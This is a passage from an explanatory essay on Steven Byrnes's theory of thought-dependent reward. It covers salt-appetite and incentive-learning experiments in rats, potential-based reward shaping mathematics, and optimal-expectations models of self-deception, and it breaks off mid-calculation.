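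The steering subsystem uses these predictions to produce a number that Byrnes calls *valence*, which determines whether the animal acts on its current thought. The subsystem can either copy the general prediction or replace it using an innate rule. Suppose the salt lever has a general prediction of −0.89 and a salt prediction of 0.89. In a healthy rat, the innate rule for salt doesn't apply, so valence is −0.89 and the rat retreats. In a salt-depleted rat, the rule applies and sets valence to 1, so the rat approaches. The control lever's general and salt predictions are both 0, so even in a depleted rat the rule doesn't apply and valence copies the general prediction of 0. The predictions are the same in both bodily states, and only the steering subsystem's response to them changes.

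Valence only partly corresponds to reward in the textbook equations. It is a learned value when the steering subsystem copies the general prediction, but it acts as a reward signal when an innate rule replaces that prediction. In this theory, reward depends on thought in the second case.

The 2020 post also suggested that animals should respond correctly to any new need the first time. Byrnes didn't yet know about the research on incentive learning, in which animals often have to try an outcome in their new state before they act on it. In the 2024 account, an animal responds without that experience only if the relevant bodily prediction reaches the steering subsystem at the right moment. Anthony Dickinson, who had run some of the most important incentive learning experiments, read an early draft with a somewhat different thesis and, in Byrnes's words, criticised it devastatingly. Byrnes is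 also less certain about the salt rats, since he now accepts that they could have been generalising from earlier meals.

### The lever was in view

Even if an innate rule responds to a prediction of salt, the experiment doesn't show that imagination can produce that prediction. When the rats ran to the lever, it was in front of them and a sound was playing. A rule that responded only to what the rats were seeing and hearing would have produced the same behaviour.

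Suppose neuron A is active only when the rat sees the lever, while neuron B is active when the rat either sees or imagines it. If a reader is connected to both, the two connection strengths start at 0 and training always changes them by the same amount, so each ends up at 0.5. Other readers might be connected to only one of these neurons.

| Neurons connected to the reader | Output when the rat sees the lever | Output when the rat only imagines it |
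|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 |

The experiment tested only the situation in the middle column, where all three readers give the same output. Real brains may well contain both kinds of neuron. In a January 2026 addition to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests that real experience and imagination both activate some brain signals, while only real experience activates others. He thinks the second kind probably includes smell signals that pass from the nose through the olfactory bulb to the amygdala.

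Retraining on real taste could also make a reader less sensitive to imagination. If the rat imagines the lever ten times without tasting salt, and the reader learns at the same rate as before each time the taste is missing, neuron B's connection falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Neuron A's connection doesn't change, because A isn't active. If the rat keeps alternating between idle imagining and real lever trials, the reader will eventually rely on A alone. It could still respond to thoughts that usually lead to salt, such as a plan to walk to a salt lick that the animal then carries out.

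Other details of the rats' behaviour don't settle the question. The rat that went to the slot in the wall before the lever emerged seems to have expected something, but the slot was in view too. The "liking" movements that rats made with empty mouths suggest that a prediction of salt had reached the circuits that control reactions to taste, but the sight of the lever could have been enough to produce that prediction.

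Byrnes thinks psychologists pay too much attention to external cues because they inherited their vocabulary from behaviourism. A predictor can respond to a sudden loud sound because the sound produces a recognisable pattern of activity in the auditory cortex. A rat's plan to turn left is also a pattern of activity in its cortex, and he sees no reason why a predictor couldn't learn to recognise it. This is a good reason to look for responses to imagined events. But he adds that rats' thoughts about consequences that aren't immediate tend not to set off strong bodily predictions. If so, rats are a poor species for testing the most distinctive part of his theory.

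A reward system that responded only to sights and sounds would technically be reading thoughts, since a thought here can be something the animal perceives. But an experimenter who knew the rat's training, its sodium level and what was in the cage could work out its reward without knowing what it was thinking. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that this information isn't always enough to predict the reward. A test would have to vary the thought while keeping what the animal sees and hears the same, which would probably require recording from the brain.

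### What anatomy can show

The evidence for innate circuits that respond to needs is fairly good, including the salt appetite of unweaned pups. Asterisk reports that Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if these regions contain many specialised rules and the cortex contains a more uniform learning system. But the evidence is indirect, because regions that control breathing, hormones and body temperature would probably need many cell types anyway.

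In the mouse hypothalamus, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons involved in an unpleasant state that isolation produces and that makes mice seek company. David Anderson's laboratory found a circuit there that controls mating by combining the animal's drive with social contact. Like the salt rule, this circuit combines a need with another input, but that input is contact with a real mouse rather than a prediction that one is coming.

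There is less evidence for the thought readers. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns associations. This looks like a set of predictors with separate training signals, so the arrangement Byrnes's theory needs may be very old, though this doesn't show that flies imagine anything.

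Songbirds come closer to having a reward that depends on thought. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times, and some of its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. These error signals are much weaker when the bird sings to a mate. The reward signal therefore depends on something the bird has learned and on whether it is practising or courting. But the bird is comparing the memory with a note it has just sung, so this is still not a reward for an imagined event.

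The salt experiments offer a more direct way to look for a reader. In Byrnes's account, the prediction of salt is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, so neurons in a reader should respond to a salt cue in both states. The ventral pallidum neurons that Tindell's group recorded in 2009 don't fit, because they responded strongly to the salt tone only after the rats were depleted of salt. They could be responding to the result of the innate rule. The Fos measurements are tentative evidence for a reader in the nucleus accumbens shell, one of the places where Byrnes locates bodily predictors, but they don't include the shell's response to the lever when the rat isn't depleted.

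Byrnes has changed his proposed location for the salt reader several times. In 2020 he placed it mainly in the amygdala. Six months later he suggested the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, and in 2022 a loop that included the anterior insula and ventral striatum. His 2024 account places the bodily predictors in parts of the extended striatum. Revising an anatomical guess is reasonable, but these changes suggest that the theory has mostly guided the search for a location and has been tested little against the anatomy. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes, and its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. Even so, the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and suggests that testing it properly would require very large brain-mapping projects.

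### How much of the world model is innate?

The case for a thought reader also depends on how much of the world model an animal has to learn. Byrnes grants that an adult brain may contain something like a module for food and another for navigation. But he thinks learning produces them, just as training produces specialised parts in an artificial neural network that started out random.

The objection doesn't require whole modules to be innate. Taste signals enter the cortex in one particular region. If the genome also determines roughly which neurons there respond to salt, then the neurons that represent salt are in a roughly fixed place, even though those that represent the lever are not. Learning could connect the lever neurons to the salt neurons, and an innate connection could carry the salt neurons' activity to the hypothalamus. This is close to Byrnes's abandoned idea of tapping the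 cortex, and to Pavlov's stimulus substitution. It would explain the salt rats' behavior without a separate reader.

Innate structure can also help a learned predictor. Asterisk describes a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 to explain how infants learn to recognise hands. The model starts with a simple innate detector for events in which one object makes another move. Whatever causes the movement is probably a hand, so the detector provides labels from which the infant can learn what hands look like. Adding the assumption that people tend to look toward hands lets the model learn to judge where someone is looking.

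The salt reader would use the tongue as its innate detector in the same way. The brain may not need a reader for salt if the cortex has innate salt neurons that the lever can come to activate through learning. Shame in front of an admired scientist is harder to explain this way, because no sense organ detects scientists and the concept of a scientist has no obvious fixed place in the cortex.

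## Why would the agent not collect reward by daydreaming?

Suppose a thought reader does respond to imagined salt, and an innate circuit turns its output into reward whenever the body lacks sodium. A depleted rat could then earn reward without going anywhere, just by sitting in a corner and thinking of salt. If each moment of imagining brings a reward of 0.6 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, a rat that keeps it up for ever collects

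$$0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + \dots = 6,$$

while a mouthful of real salt might bring a reward of 1. Eating enough salt would also end the shortage, and with it the reward for imagining salt, so the rat would have a reason to stay depleted.

Two commenters saw problems with the proposal in Byrnes's 2020 post. ADifferentAnonymous reported having no desire to fantasise about a dinner that was already on its way. adamShimi pointed out that if thoughts of salt always bring reward, the reward could strengthen whatever the rat decides to do next, so a rat that thought of salt and then groomed itself might learn to groom. adamShimi also doubted that the proposal removed the need for trial and error, since the rat has to hit on a plan before the plan can be rewarded. Byrnes agreed that rewarding the thought of salt as such made no sense, and added a correction to the post.

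### Rewarding the change

In the corrected version, reward follows the *change* in how strongly the cortex imagines or expects the taste of salt. The rat gets some reward when it first considers tasting salt and more as the idea becomes a definite plan. If it drops the idea, it gets a negative reward.

Byrnes explained this with the example of someone choosing dinner. Thinking of beans raises the person's expectations, which is pleasant. Then they remember there are no beans in the house, and the disappointment undoes the pleasure. Thinking of porridge raises their expectations again, a little more with each step that makes the plan firmer. When they eat the porridge, the expectation ends, but the food makes up for it.

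He added that this might be related to potential-based reward shaping. It is, and working out the mathematics shows exactly when the agent can no longer gain by daydreaming.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A reward that comes only at the end of a long task is hard to find by trial and error, so engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards for progress. This is called *shaping*, and it can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

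Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it without limit. If moving back also carries a penalty of 3, a round trip gives −2, the same as without the bonus. A rat that gained reward for starting to think of salt, and lost none for stopping, would be in the same position as the bicycle.

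The slides present a result from a paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and give the agent an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. For the rat, the state includes whatever it is thinking. Let the potential be 0.6 while the rat imagines salt and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. Taking up the thought then earns $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0 = 0.54$, and dropping it earns $0.9 \times 0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. If the rat drops the thought one step after taking it up, the loss counts for only $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ when seen from the start, so the two cancel exactly.

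The rat gains nothing by daydreaming forever, either. Each further step of imagining earns $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.06$. These losses add up to $0.06 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.54$, which again equals what the rat gained at the beginning.

Byrnes stated his rule without the discount, using the plain change $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The table compares the three rules, with every total discounted to the moment the rat starts.

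| What the rat does | Reward for the level of imagining | Reward for the plain change | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines salt for one step, then stops | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Starts and stops on alternate steps for ever | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Imagines salt for ever | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for artificial agents, between direct shaping, which rewards the current level of some quantity, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in it. Switching to improvement provides most of the benefit. But rewarding the plain change still leaves a net reward of 0.06 per cycle, because the loss comes later than the gain and so counts for less. An agent could collect this reward repeatedly by starting and stopping, and it would get even more by never stopping.

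How much this matters depends on the discount. At $\gamma = 0.999$ a cycle yields only 0.0006, although an endless daydream still yields 0.6. ADifferentAnonymous noticed this remaining problem and suggested that daydreams take effort to keep up. Potential-based shaping differs from the plain change only in that it subtracts $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, which is 0.06 at $\gamma = 0.9$, on every step when the rat has salt in mind. If the effort of imagining salt reduced reward by that amount, Byrnes's rule would become exact shaping.

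A loophole also does no harm until the agent learns to use it. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that an agent that plans ahead generally pursues whatever it has learned to value, which need not be the reward signal itself. Once the idea of eating candy predicts certain rewards well, no prediction error remains to make another idea attractive, such as the idea of particular signals in the agent's own brain, even if the agent discovers that this other idea predicts the same rewards. An agent could therefore know that daydreaming produces reward and have no desire to do it. This argument is stronger against deliberate scheming than against habit, because a rat that happened to drift into starting and stopping would at first get a small unpredicted gain, which is enough to form a habit.

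### Why the goal needs real salt

The cancellation in the example isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Over any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the discounted total of the extra reward is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after $\Phi(s_0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the agent began, which it can no longer change. Ng and colleagues used this to prove that a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

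The proof has conditions that an animal might break. Without discounting, the potential has to be 0 in the task's final state. Otherwise an agent could finish while still expecting salt and keep the reward it had gained from that expectation. The rat's potential also changes over time, because its need for sodium rises and falls and the thought reader keeps learning. *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the mathematics, credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the result to potentials that vary with time. The extension requires subtracting the potential the agent actually had at the previous step. Suppose the rat's need halves while it is thinking of salt, so that the potential falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The shaping reward for that step should then be $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.33$. If the brain subtracted reward only when the rat dropped the thought, and not when its need fell, the rat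 could gain reward by taking up thoughts of salt when it needed salt and dropping them without penalty after a meal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to be safe if the designer knows nothing about how the world works. Other forms may still be harmless in a particular world. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes to a reward function that leave the best policies unchanged. Evolution adapted rats to one world, so something rougher than the formula might be enough for a rat's brain, such as a plain change plus some effort.

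Now let the rat think of salt and then eat it, with real salt worth 1. Taking up the thought earns 0.54. On the next step the rat gets 1 for the salt and loses 0.6 because the expectation ends. The plan is worth

$$0.54 + 0.9 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.9,$$

which is what it would have been worth with no reward for thoughts at all. If real salt brought nothing, the plan would be worth 0. So if reward for thoughts takes this form, it can't be what makes salt worth having in the long run. The reward for real salt has to do that, and it needs only the world and the body as inputs.

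Thought-dependent reward can still affect what an agent does while it is learning, because the proof is only about the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find. The rats had to act before they had tasted anything. Their first choice depended on the values they had at the time, and shaping can change those a great deal. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would equal the true value of each state. The agent's learned values could then all stay at 0, because the potential would already supply the true values. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent had to cross a grid in which its moves succeeded 80% of the time, and the potential was a simple guess at the number of moves left. Even a guess half that size made learning faster.

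An innate circuit that tracks the value of salt to the body could supply a potential close to the ideal. Suppose the potential of expecting salt one step away is −0.9 in a healthy rat and 0.9 in a depleted one. Training on the lever then adds nothing to the learned value, because the potential already accounts for how nasty the salt is. When the injections raise the potential to 0.9, they change the rat's whole evaluation of the lever, and the rat can run to it at once.

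The problem with Byrnes's 2020 rule is that it applied only when the body lacked salt. With no potential during training, the rat would learn in the ordinary way that expecting salt has a value of −0.9. A potential of 0.9 on the day of the test would only cancel that value, leaving the rat indifferent. The circuit has to work whether or not the body lacks salt, or else outweigh everything the rat has learned. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* avoids this problem by letting an innate rule replace the general prediction instead of adding to it. By 2022 Byrnes had stopped using the story about change to explain the lever experiment. He thought it was right in other contexts, "Just probably not here".

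### Information without profit

ADifferentAnonymous noticed another effect of the correction. When someone decides to imagine food, imagines it, and then stops, the imagining brings a reward and the stopping takes it away, so they gain no reward overall. But the size of the first reward depends on how good the food would be, so they now know how good it would be.

The equations bear this out. Suppose a rat is about to imagine salt for one step and knows that it will then stop. The learned value of the imagining state is −0.6, since the only thing to come is the loss. Taking up the thought produces a prediction error of

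$$\delta = 0.54 + 0.9 \times (-0.6) - 0 = 0.$$

The reward signal is 0.54, which is no better than predicted. Byrnes suggested that people may be aware only of prediction errors, not of reward. If so, the imagining would barely feel like anything. A planner that receives the reward signal can still recover the potential, 0.6, by dividing 0.54 by 0.9.

If the rat is hungrier for salt than it realised, it may have expected a potential of only 0.3. ADifferentAnonymous supposed that the large reward would immediately make the rat expect an equally large loss, again leaving no error. If the rat's learned values instead take time to adjust, it gets an error of $0.54 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ when it imagines the salt and −0.3 when it stops. These errors also cancel after discounting, but the rest of the brain has learned from the first one that salt is worth more than it thought.

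A reward that nets to zero can therefore serve the same function as a reward-query channel, without a separate connection for the reply. The innate circuit also doesn't need to distinguish between a real expectation of salt in the cortex and a hypothetical one.

The two mechanisms still differ. A planner sends a query when it has a use for the answer, whereas a reward for thoughts arrives whenever the thought does, and seeing a lever can make a rat think of salt without any planning. The lever experiment therefore slightly favours thought-dependent reward, because the rats had no decision to make that could affect the salt.

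Rewards also change learned values, while the answer to a query need not. Take a depleted rat whose learned values all start at 0 and change by half of each error. It sees a lever, thinks of salt, and gives up the thought. The reward of 0.54 for thinking of salt raises the value of seeing the lever to 0.27, and the loss from giving up the thought lowers the value of thinking of salt to −0.3. The lever's value stays at 0.27 after the next repetition, falls to 0.20 after the one after that, and eventually returns to 0, as the theorem requires. Until then, the rat likes the lever more than it should. If the rat had used a query and ignored the answer, the lever's value would have stayed at 0.

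The mechanisms differ most when the reader makes a mistake. Suppose it responds to a dripping tap as if salt were on the way. With shaping, the rat gains 0.54 for paying attention to the tap and loses 0.6 when no salt comes. After enough disappointments, the learned value of waiting by the tap cancels the initial gain, because the theorem holds for *any* potential, even a mistaken one. A planner that estimates the value of waiting by the tap gets the same wrong estimate every time, and will keep being misled unless it also tracks how its earlier estimates turned out. Both mechanisms could send the rat to the tap the first time, so this difference would appear only with repetition.

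### Believing good news

Imagining salt while knowing there isn't any is fairly harmless, but believing that salt is on the way is more dangerous, because the rat may then stop looking for it. A reward that depends on expectation gives an agent some reason to expect good things whether or not they will happen.

Byrnes considers someone who gets the idea that a wad of cash has appeared in their wallet. The idea is pleasant, but sooner or later they look, and the disappointment makes the idea less attractive next time. They could avoid the disappointment by not looking, or by deciding that they must have put the money in the bank. Byrnes grants that people do this sort of thing, and in November 2020 he gave the example of the millions of Americans on each side who believed their candidate would be president for the next four years.

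He thinks brains have two main defences. One is that the world model learns from sensory input, not from reward. If a door handle has clicked every time you opened the door, you can't help expecting the click. The model also has to be consistent, so nobody can picture an object that is stationary and dancing at once.

The other defence relies on thoughts having parts, each with its own learned value. A hungry person with an empty cupboard might try to believe that food has appeared in it. "I will find food" is an attractive thought, but it comes with another, "I am fooling myself", which has been followed by disappointment the last ten times. If the first is worth 0.6 and the second −0.8, and the values add, the whole thought is worth −0.2. The person can't leave out the unpleasant part, because it has correctly predicted what they see in the cupboard.

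Both defences work only if the belief is tested. People test their beliefs about cupboards and door handles many times a day, but a belief about who will win an election is tested once every four years, and some beliefs are never tested. The thought "I am fooling myself" also has to occur to the person before its bad value can help, and it doesn't occur to a sincere believer.

A commenter quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* raises the opposite problem, arguing that people wouldn't remember and obsess over terrible events if the brain simply reinforced pleasant beliefs. The commenter suggests that the brain learns something like a topographic map of value, threats included, and acts on its slope. Such a map is close to a potential. If the thought of a threat has a potential of −0.6, taking it up gives a reward of −0.54 and dropping it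 a step later gives +0.6. These cancel after discounting, so the agent gains nothing overall by looking away. This removes a reason to avoid bad thoughts, though it doesn't explain why people dwell on them.

Economists have asked how much self-deception would be *best* for an agent that enjoys looking forward to things. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the assumption that people's happiness at any moment includes the pleasures they expect. They define a person's well-being over $T$ periods as

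$$W = E\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{E}_t[U]\right],$$

where $U$ is the utility of everything the person consumes over a lifetime, $\hat{E}_t$ is the average the person believes in at time $t$, and $E$ is the true average. Optimal beliefs are the ones that make $W$ as large as possible. People act on these beliefs, so someone who enjoys believing that they will be rich tomorrow also saves too little today.

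Some optimism is nearly always better than none. The payoff is nearly flat around the best decision, so a slightly worse decision reduces it very little, while a small change in belief brings a proportional gain in pleasure. Suppose that raising a probability by $\varepsilon$ above the truth adds $0.2\varepsilon$ of anticipation and loses $\varepsilon^2$ through worse decisions. A bias of 0.01 then adds 0.002 and loses 0.0001. The best bias is 0.1, and at 0.2 the loss equals the gain.

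In one of their examples, identical investors can buy or bet against a risky asset whose true probability of doing well is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe the probability is 0.82 and buy, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against the asset, so nobody believes the true probability. The second group is pessimistic about the asset but optimistic about its own bets. In the model, though, people cannot believe they will win a lottery without holding a ticket, and the bias works only because they don't know they have it.

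With fewer limits on its beliefs, an agent acts much like the daydreaming rat. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes an agent that must reach a target through some combination of costly effort and luck. Luck averages zero, so the agent should sensibly make half the effort it would need to reach the target by effort alone. But if it values optimism and can believe whatever it likes, it becomes certain that luck alone will get it to the target. It then makes no effort, expects a perfect result, and ends up worse off on average.

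Unlike an agent with potential-based shaping, these agents never have to give back the reward they get from anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker's investors enjoy their hopes in the first period and are poorer if the asset does badly, but the disappointment doesn't cancel the earlier pleasure. If it did, well-being would depend only on what they finally consumed, and Brunnermeier and Parker note that rational beliefs would then be best. Whether disappointment fully cancels the pleasure of anticipation depends on how actual brains work. If it cancels only part of the pleasure, some optimism improves well-being, but if disappointment hurts more than anticipation pleased, pessimism is better.

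Even where optimism is beneficial, the model predicts less of it when mistakes do more harm. Brunnermeier and Parker cite experiments in which people gave optimistic probabilities mainly when nothing depended on them. A rat that is badly short of sodium could be seriously harmed by a mistake about where the salt is, so it should be especially unlikely to deceive itself about that.

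## Why do animals sometimes fail to act on a new need?

Salt-depleted rats were attracted to a cue for salt before they had tasted any salt in that state. With thirst, however, Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats often went on working as though their bodily state had not changed, even though thirst looks like an easier case because every rat has been thirsty before.

### Hungry rats that became thirsty

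In the thirst experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain, so that the rats couldn't find out during the test what a drink was now worth. The thirsty rats tried both actions, but worked no harder at the one that had earned sugar water than at the one that had earned pellets. Byrnes knows the experiment from a 2002 review by Dickinson and Balleine. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) credits it to earlier work by Dickinson and Dawson.

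Other rats first had sessions in which pellets and sugar water arrived occasionally, with no lever or chain in the cage. Rats that were thirsty during these sessions later pressed much more for sugar water when tested thirsty, while rats that had been hungry during them showed no preference. The first group had gained what Dickinson and Dawson call *incentive learning*, which means learning how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. The psychologist Edward Tolman had argued in 1949 that animals need this kind of experience.

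The rats with thirsty pretraining had never earned sugar water while thirsty. To favour the right action, they had to combine a memory of drinking it with what they later learned, while hungry, about which action produced it. The other rats had the same lever training, so they presumably knew just as well how to get sugar water. Habit doesn't explain the difference well either. Byrnes notes that after very long training a rat may press the lever without having the outcome in mind, but if that had happened here, the pretraining shouldn't have helped.

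Lopez and colleagues asked whether rats also need experience when they become *less* thirsty. For six days, 32 rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and unlimited water. Half of them drank a flavoured carbohydrate solution on their thirsty days, and half drank it on the days with unlimited water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half of each group got unlimited water. The table gives their presses as a percentage of those in the last training session, first when pressing the lever delivered nothing and then when it delivered the solution again.

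| When the rats first drank the solution | State at the test | Lever disconnected | Solution back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

Only the rats in the top row pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the second row had just as much water in them, but they had never drunk the solution in that state, and they went on pressing. Every rat had been both thirsty and not thirsty during the first six days, so to press less, they needed to have drunk *this solution* while not thirsty, not just to have been in that state. Once the solution returned, the rats with plenty of water pressed less for it than the thirsty rats did, relative to their own pressing in training, so it was worth less to them. Each row had only eight rats, and the differences among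 the other three groups were not statistically reliable, so the 107% doesn't mean much by itself.

These rats could have been responding to the cage rather than to what the lever produced. In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues gave 36 rats a lever for one solution and a chain for another. Each rat had drunk one of the solutions while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats had plenty of water, they cut back on the action that earned the solution they had drunk while not thirsty. Both solutions had come in the same cage, so the rats must have known which action led to which drink.

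### What counts as the same drink?

A rat doesn't need experience with the exact drink in the test. Shipley and Colwill's result with weak sugar water suggests that a lifetime of drinking plain water while thirsty can be enough if the new drink tastes similar.

This result is also a problem for the explanation that the lever made the rats predict drinking and an innate thirst circuit responded to that prediction. Strong sugar water is wet too, so the amount of sugar should have made little difference. The result makes more sense if the rats were using learned values, which carry over to a similar taste but not to a very different one.

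The opposite change, from thirst to hunger, gave a different result. Thirsty rats that had worked for sugar water with one action and salt water with another favoured the sugar water when they became hungry, without any special pretraining. A likely reason is that thirsty rats eat less dry food, so they are also somewhat hungry and could have learned during training what sugar is worth to a hungry animal. Hungry rats that have plenty of water get no such chance to learn about thirst.

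### The lever and the flap

In 1992 Balleine reported similar results with hunger, but oddly, some of his rats adjusted one action to their new state and not another. To eat, the rats had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open its flap. He trained some rats when they were hungry and tested them when they were full. Those that had never eaten the food when full pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap. Other rats, trained when full and tested when hungry, pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

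A rat in the same bodily state seemed to value the same food differently depending on whether the rat was at the lever or at the flap. Drowsiness after a meal can't explain this, because the full rats still pressed the lever. The hungry rats pressed slowly, which rules out a general increase in energy. Byrnes imagines the full rat pressing eagerly, setting off for the food, losing its appetite on the way and wandering back until it notices the lever again.

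Byrnes raises the possibility that the flap smelled of food, but he reports that a 1995 experiment by Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues tested the effect of distance more carefully and confirmed it. Incentive learning had a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results and a larger effect on actions further from the outcome.

The same thing happens when a food has made the animal ill. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They injected some rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, straight after the session. They injected the others after a delay, so those rats had less reason to connect the illness with the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just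 as much. A planner that looked ahead to the sugar water and knew it was now bad would have given up both actions.

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In Byrnes's telling, tasting it again would have made even the idea of watermelon unappealing, so he wouldn't have gone looking for it the next time. The story illustrates the pattern, but one anecdote can't establish its cause.

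### Pressing for salt

A need for salt doesn't always affect behavior the way thirst does. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf reported that newly salt-depleted rats pressed a lever appropriately without having tasted salt while depleted, even though they had to walk to the drink after pressing. Taken alone, this result would make salt an exception to the rule about distance.

Dickinson and Nicholas repeated and extended the experiment in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified description, a cage has salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing the lever opened the door to the salt water, while the door to the plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the doors were swapped. Both doors opened equally often, so the groups got about the same experience of salt, but only one group got it by pressing the lever.

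The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and made the rats salt-depleted. Both groups pressed the lever about equally often. Rats pressed more if they were depleted, and more if they had tasted more salt in training. So the rats responded to their new need and their history with salt, but not to whether pressing had ever produced salt.

Rats that planned to get salt would have behaved differently in the two groups. In the first, pressing had led to salt, so an imagined press should have looked good. In the second, pressing had led to plain water, so a rat that planned should have preferred to wait by the other door. A reward-query channel that could evaluate the results of pressing would have produced this difference.

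Byrnes proposes that just being in the cage, and perhaps looking at the door, made the rats expect salt, and that in a salt-depleted rat an innate circuit responded to that expectation by rewarding whatever the rat was thinking of doing. On this account, the rats pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on. Other experiments support part of this account. Rats that had pressed for sodium solution while thirsty later pressed more when salt-depleted than rats that had pressed for potassium solution, so the sodium mattered, not just having earned a drink. That difference disappeared when the experimenters waited eight days after training, which Byrnes's explanation doesn't obviously predict.

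The explanation also needs to fit Robinson and Berridge's rats, which had tasted salt in their test cage at least fifty times but ignored the control lever. If the cage alone had made them eager to do anything, they should have gnawed that lever too. A thought reader could learn the difference, because the cage without the salt lever had usually not led to salt. In Dickinson and Nicholas's experiment, by contrast, the rats could still see the door to the salt water during the test. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the results, but testing it would require varying what the rats could see.

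### Two systems, or one signal that fades?

Psychologists have usually explained these results by separating Pavlovian learning from *instrumental* learning, which is learning about actions and their outcomes. In Dickinson and Balleine's account, a change in bodily state acts directly on Pavlovian responses, but an animal choosing an action relies on its memory of how good the outcome was. Dayan and Berridge likewise suggest that an animal may have to taste an outcome again before the model it uses to plan actions has the new value. On these accounts, the value of the salt lever could change at once because the lever was a Pavlovian cue, while the value of pressing the lever for sugar water could not.

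Opening the flap is harder to classify than pressing the lever. Both get the rat food, so by an ordinary definition both are instrumental. One can argue that approaching the place where food is waiting is instead a Pavlovian response, and some evidence suggests that its consequences don't control it well. In a 1960 experiment by Logan, rats got food at the end of a runway only if they took long enough to arrive, and they still ran too fast at least half the time. Byrnes isn't persuaded, and thinks that a rat running toward expected food is imagining a result it likes and acting on it, regardless of what psychologists call the behavior.

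Pavlovian cues also seem harder to revalue the further they are from the reward. Dayan and Berridge cite findings that when the value of a food changes, the value of a cue paired directly with it changes immediately, while the value of a cue for that cue changes less. They suggest there may be a similar gradient for actions. If so, the effect of distance still needs explaining even after Pavlovian learning is separated from instrumental learning.

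Dayan and Berridge also propose that after long training the predicted outcome may become less specific, which they call *defocusing*. Someone might walk toward the watermelon stalls with only a vague thought of juicy food, and remember the nausea once the thought becomes specific. Defocusing explains the watermelon case quite well but the thirsty rats less well, because even a vague thought of "something to drink" should have been enough to make them prefer sugar water to dry pellets.

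Byrnes explains the distance effect with the two kinds of prediction in his theory. A bodily prediction, such as a prediction of eating or tasting salt, fades quickly as the event gets further away or the animal has more to do before it happens. The general prediction of how well things are going fades much more slowly. He gives no formula, but a simple example shows how this difference could produce the results with the flap.

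Suppose a rat that has only pressed when hungry is now full. At the flap, food is one step away, and at the lever it is three. Let the bodily prediction of eating halve with each step and the general prediction fall by a tenth. At the flap the two predictions are 0.5 and 0.9. At the lever they are

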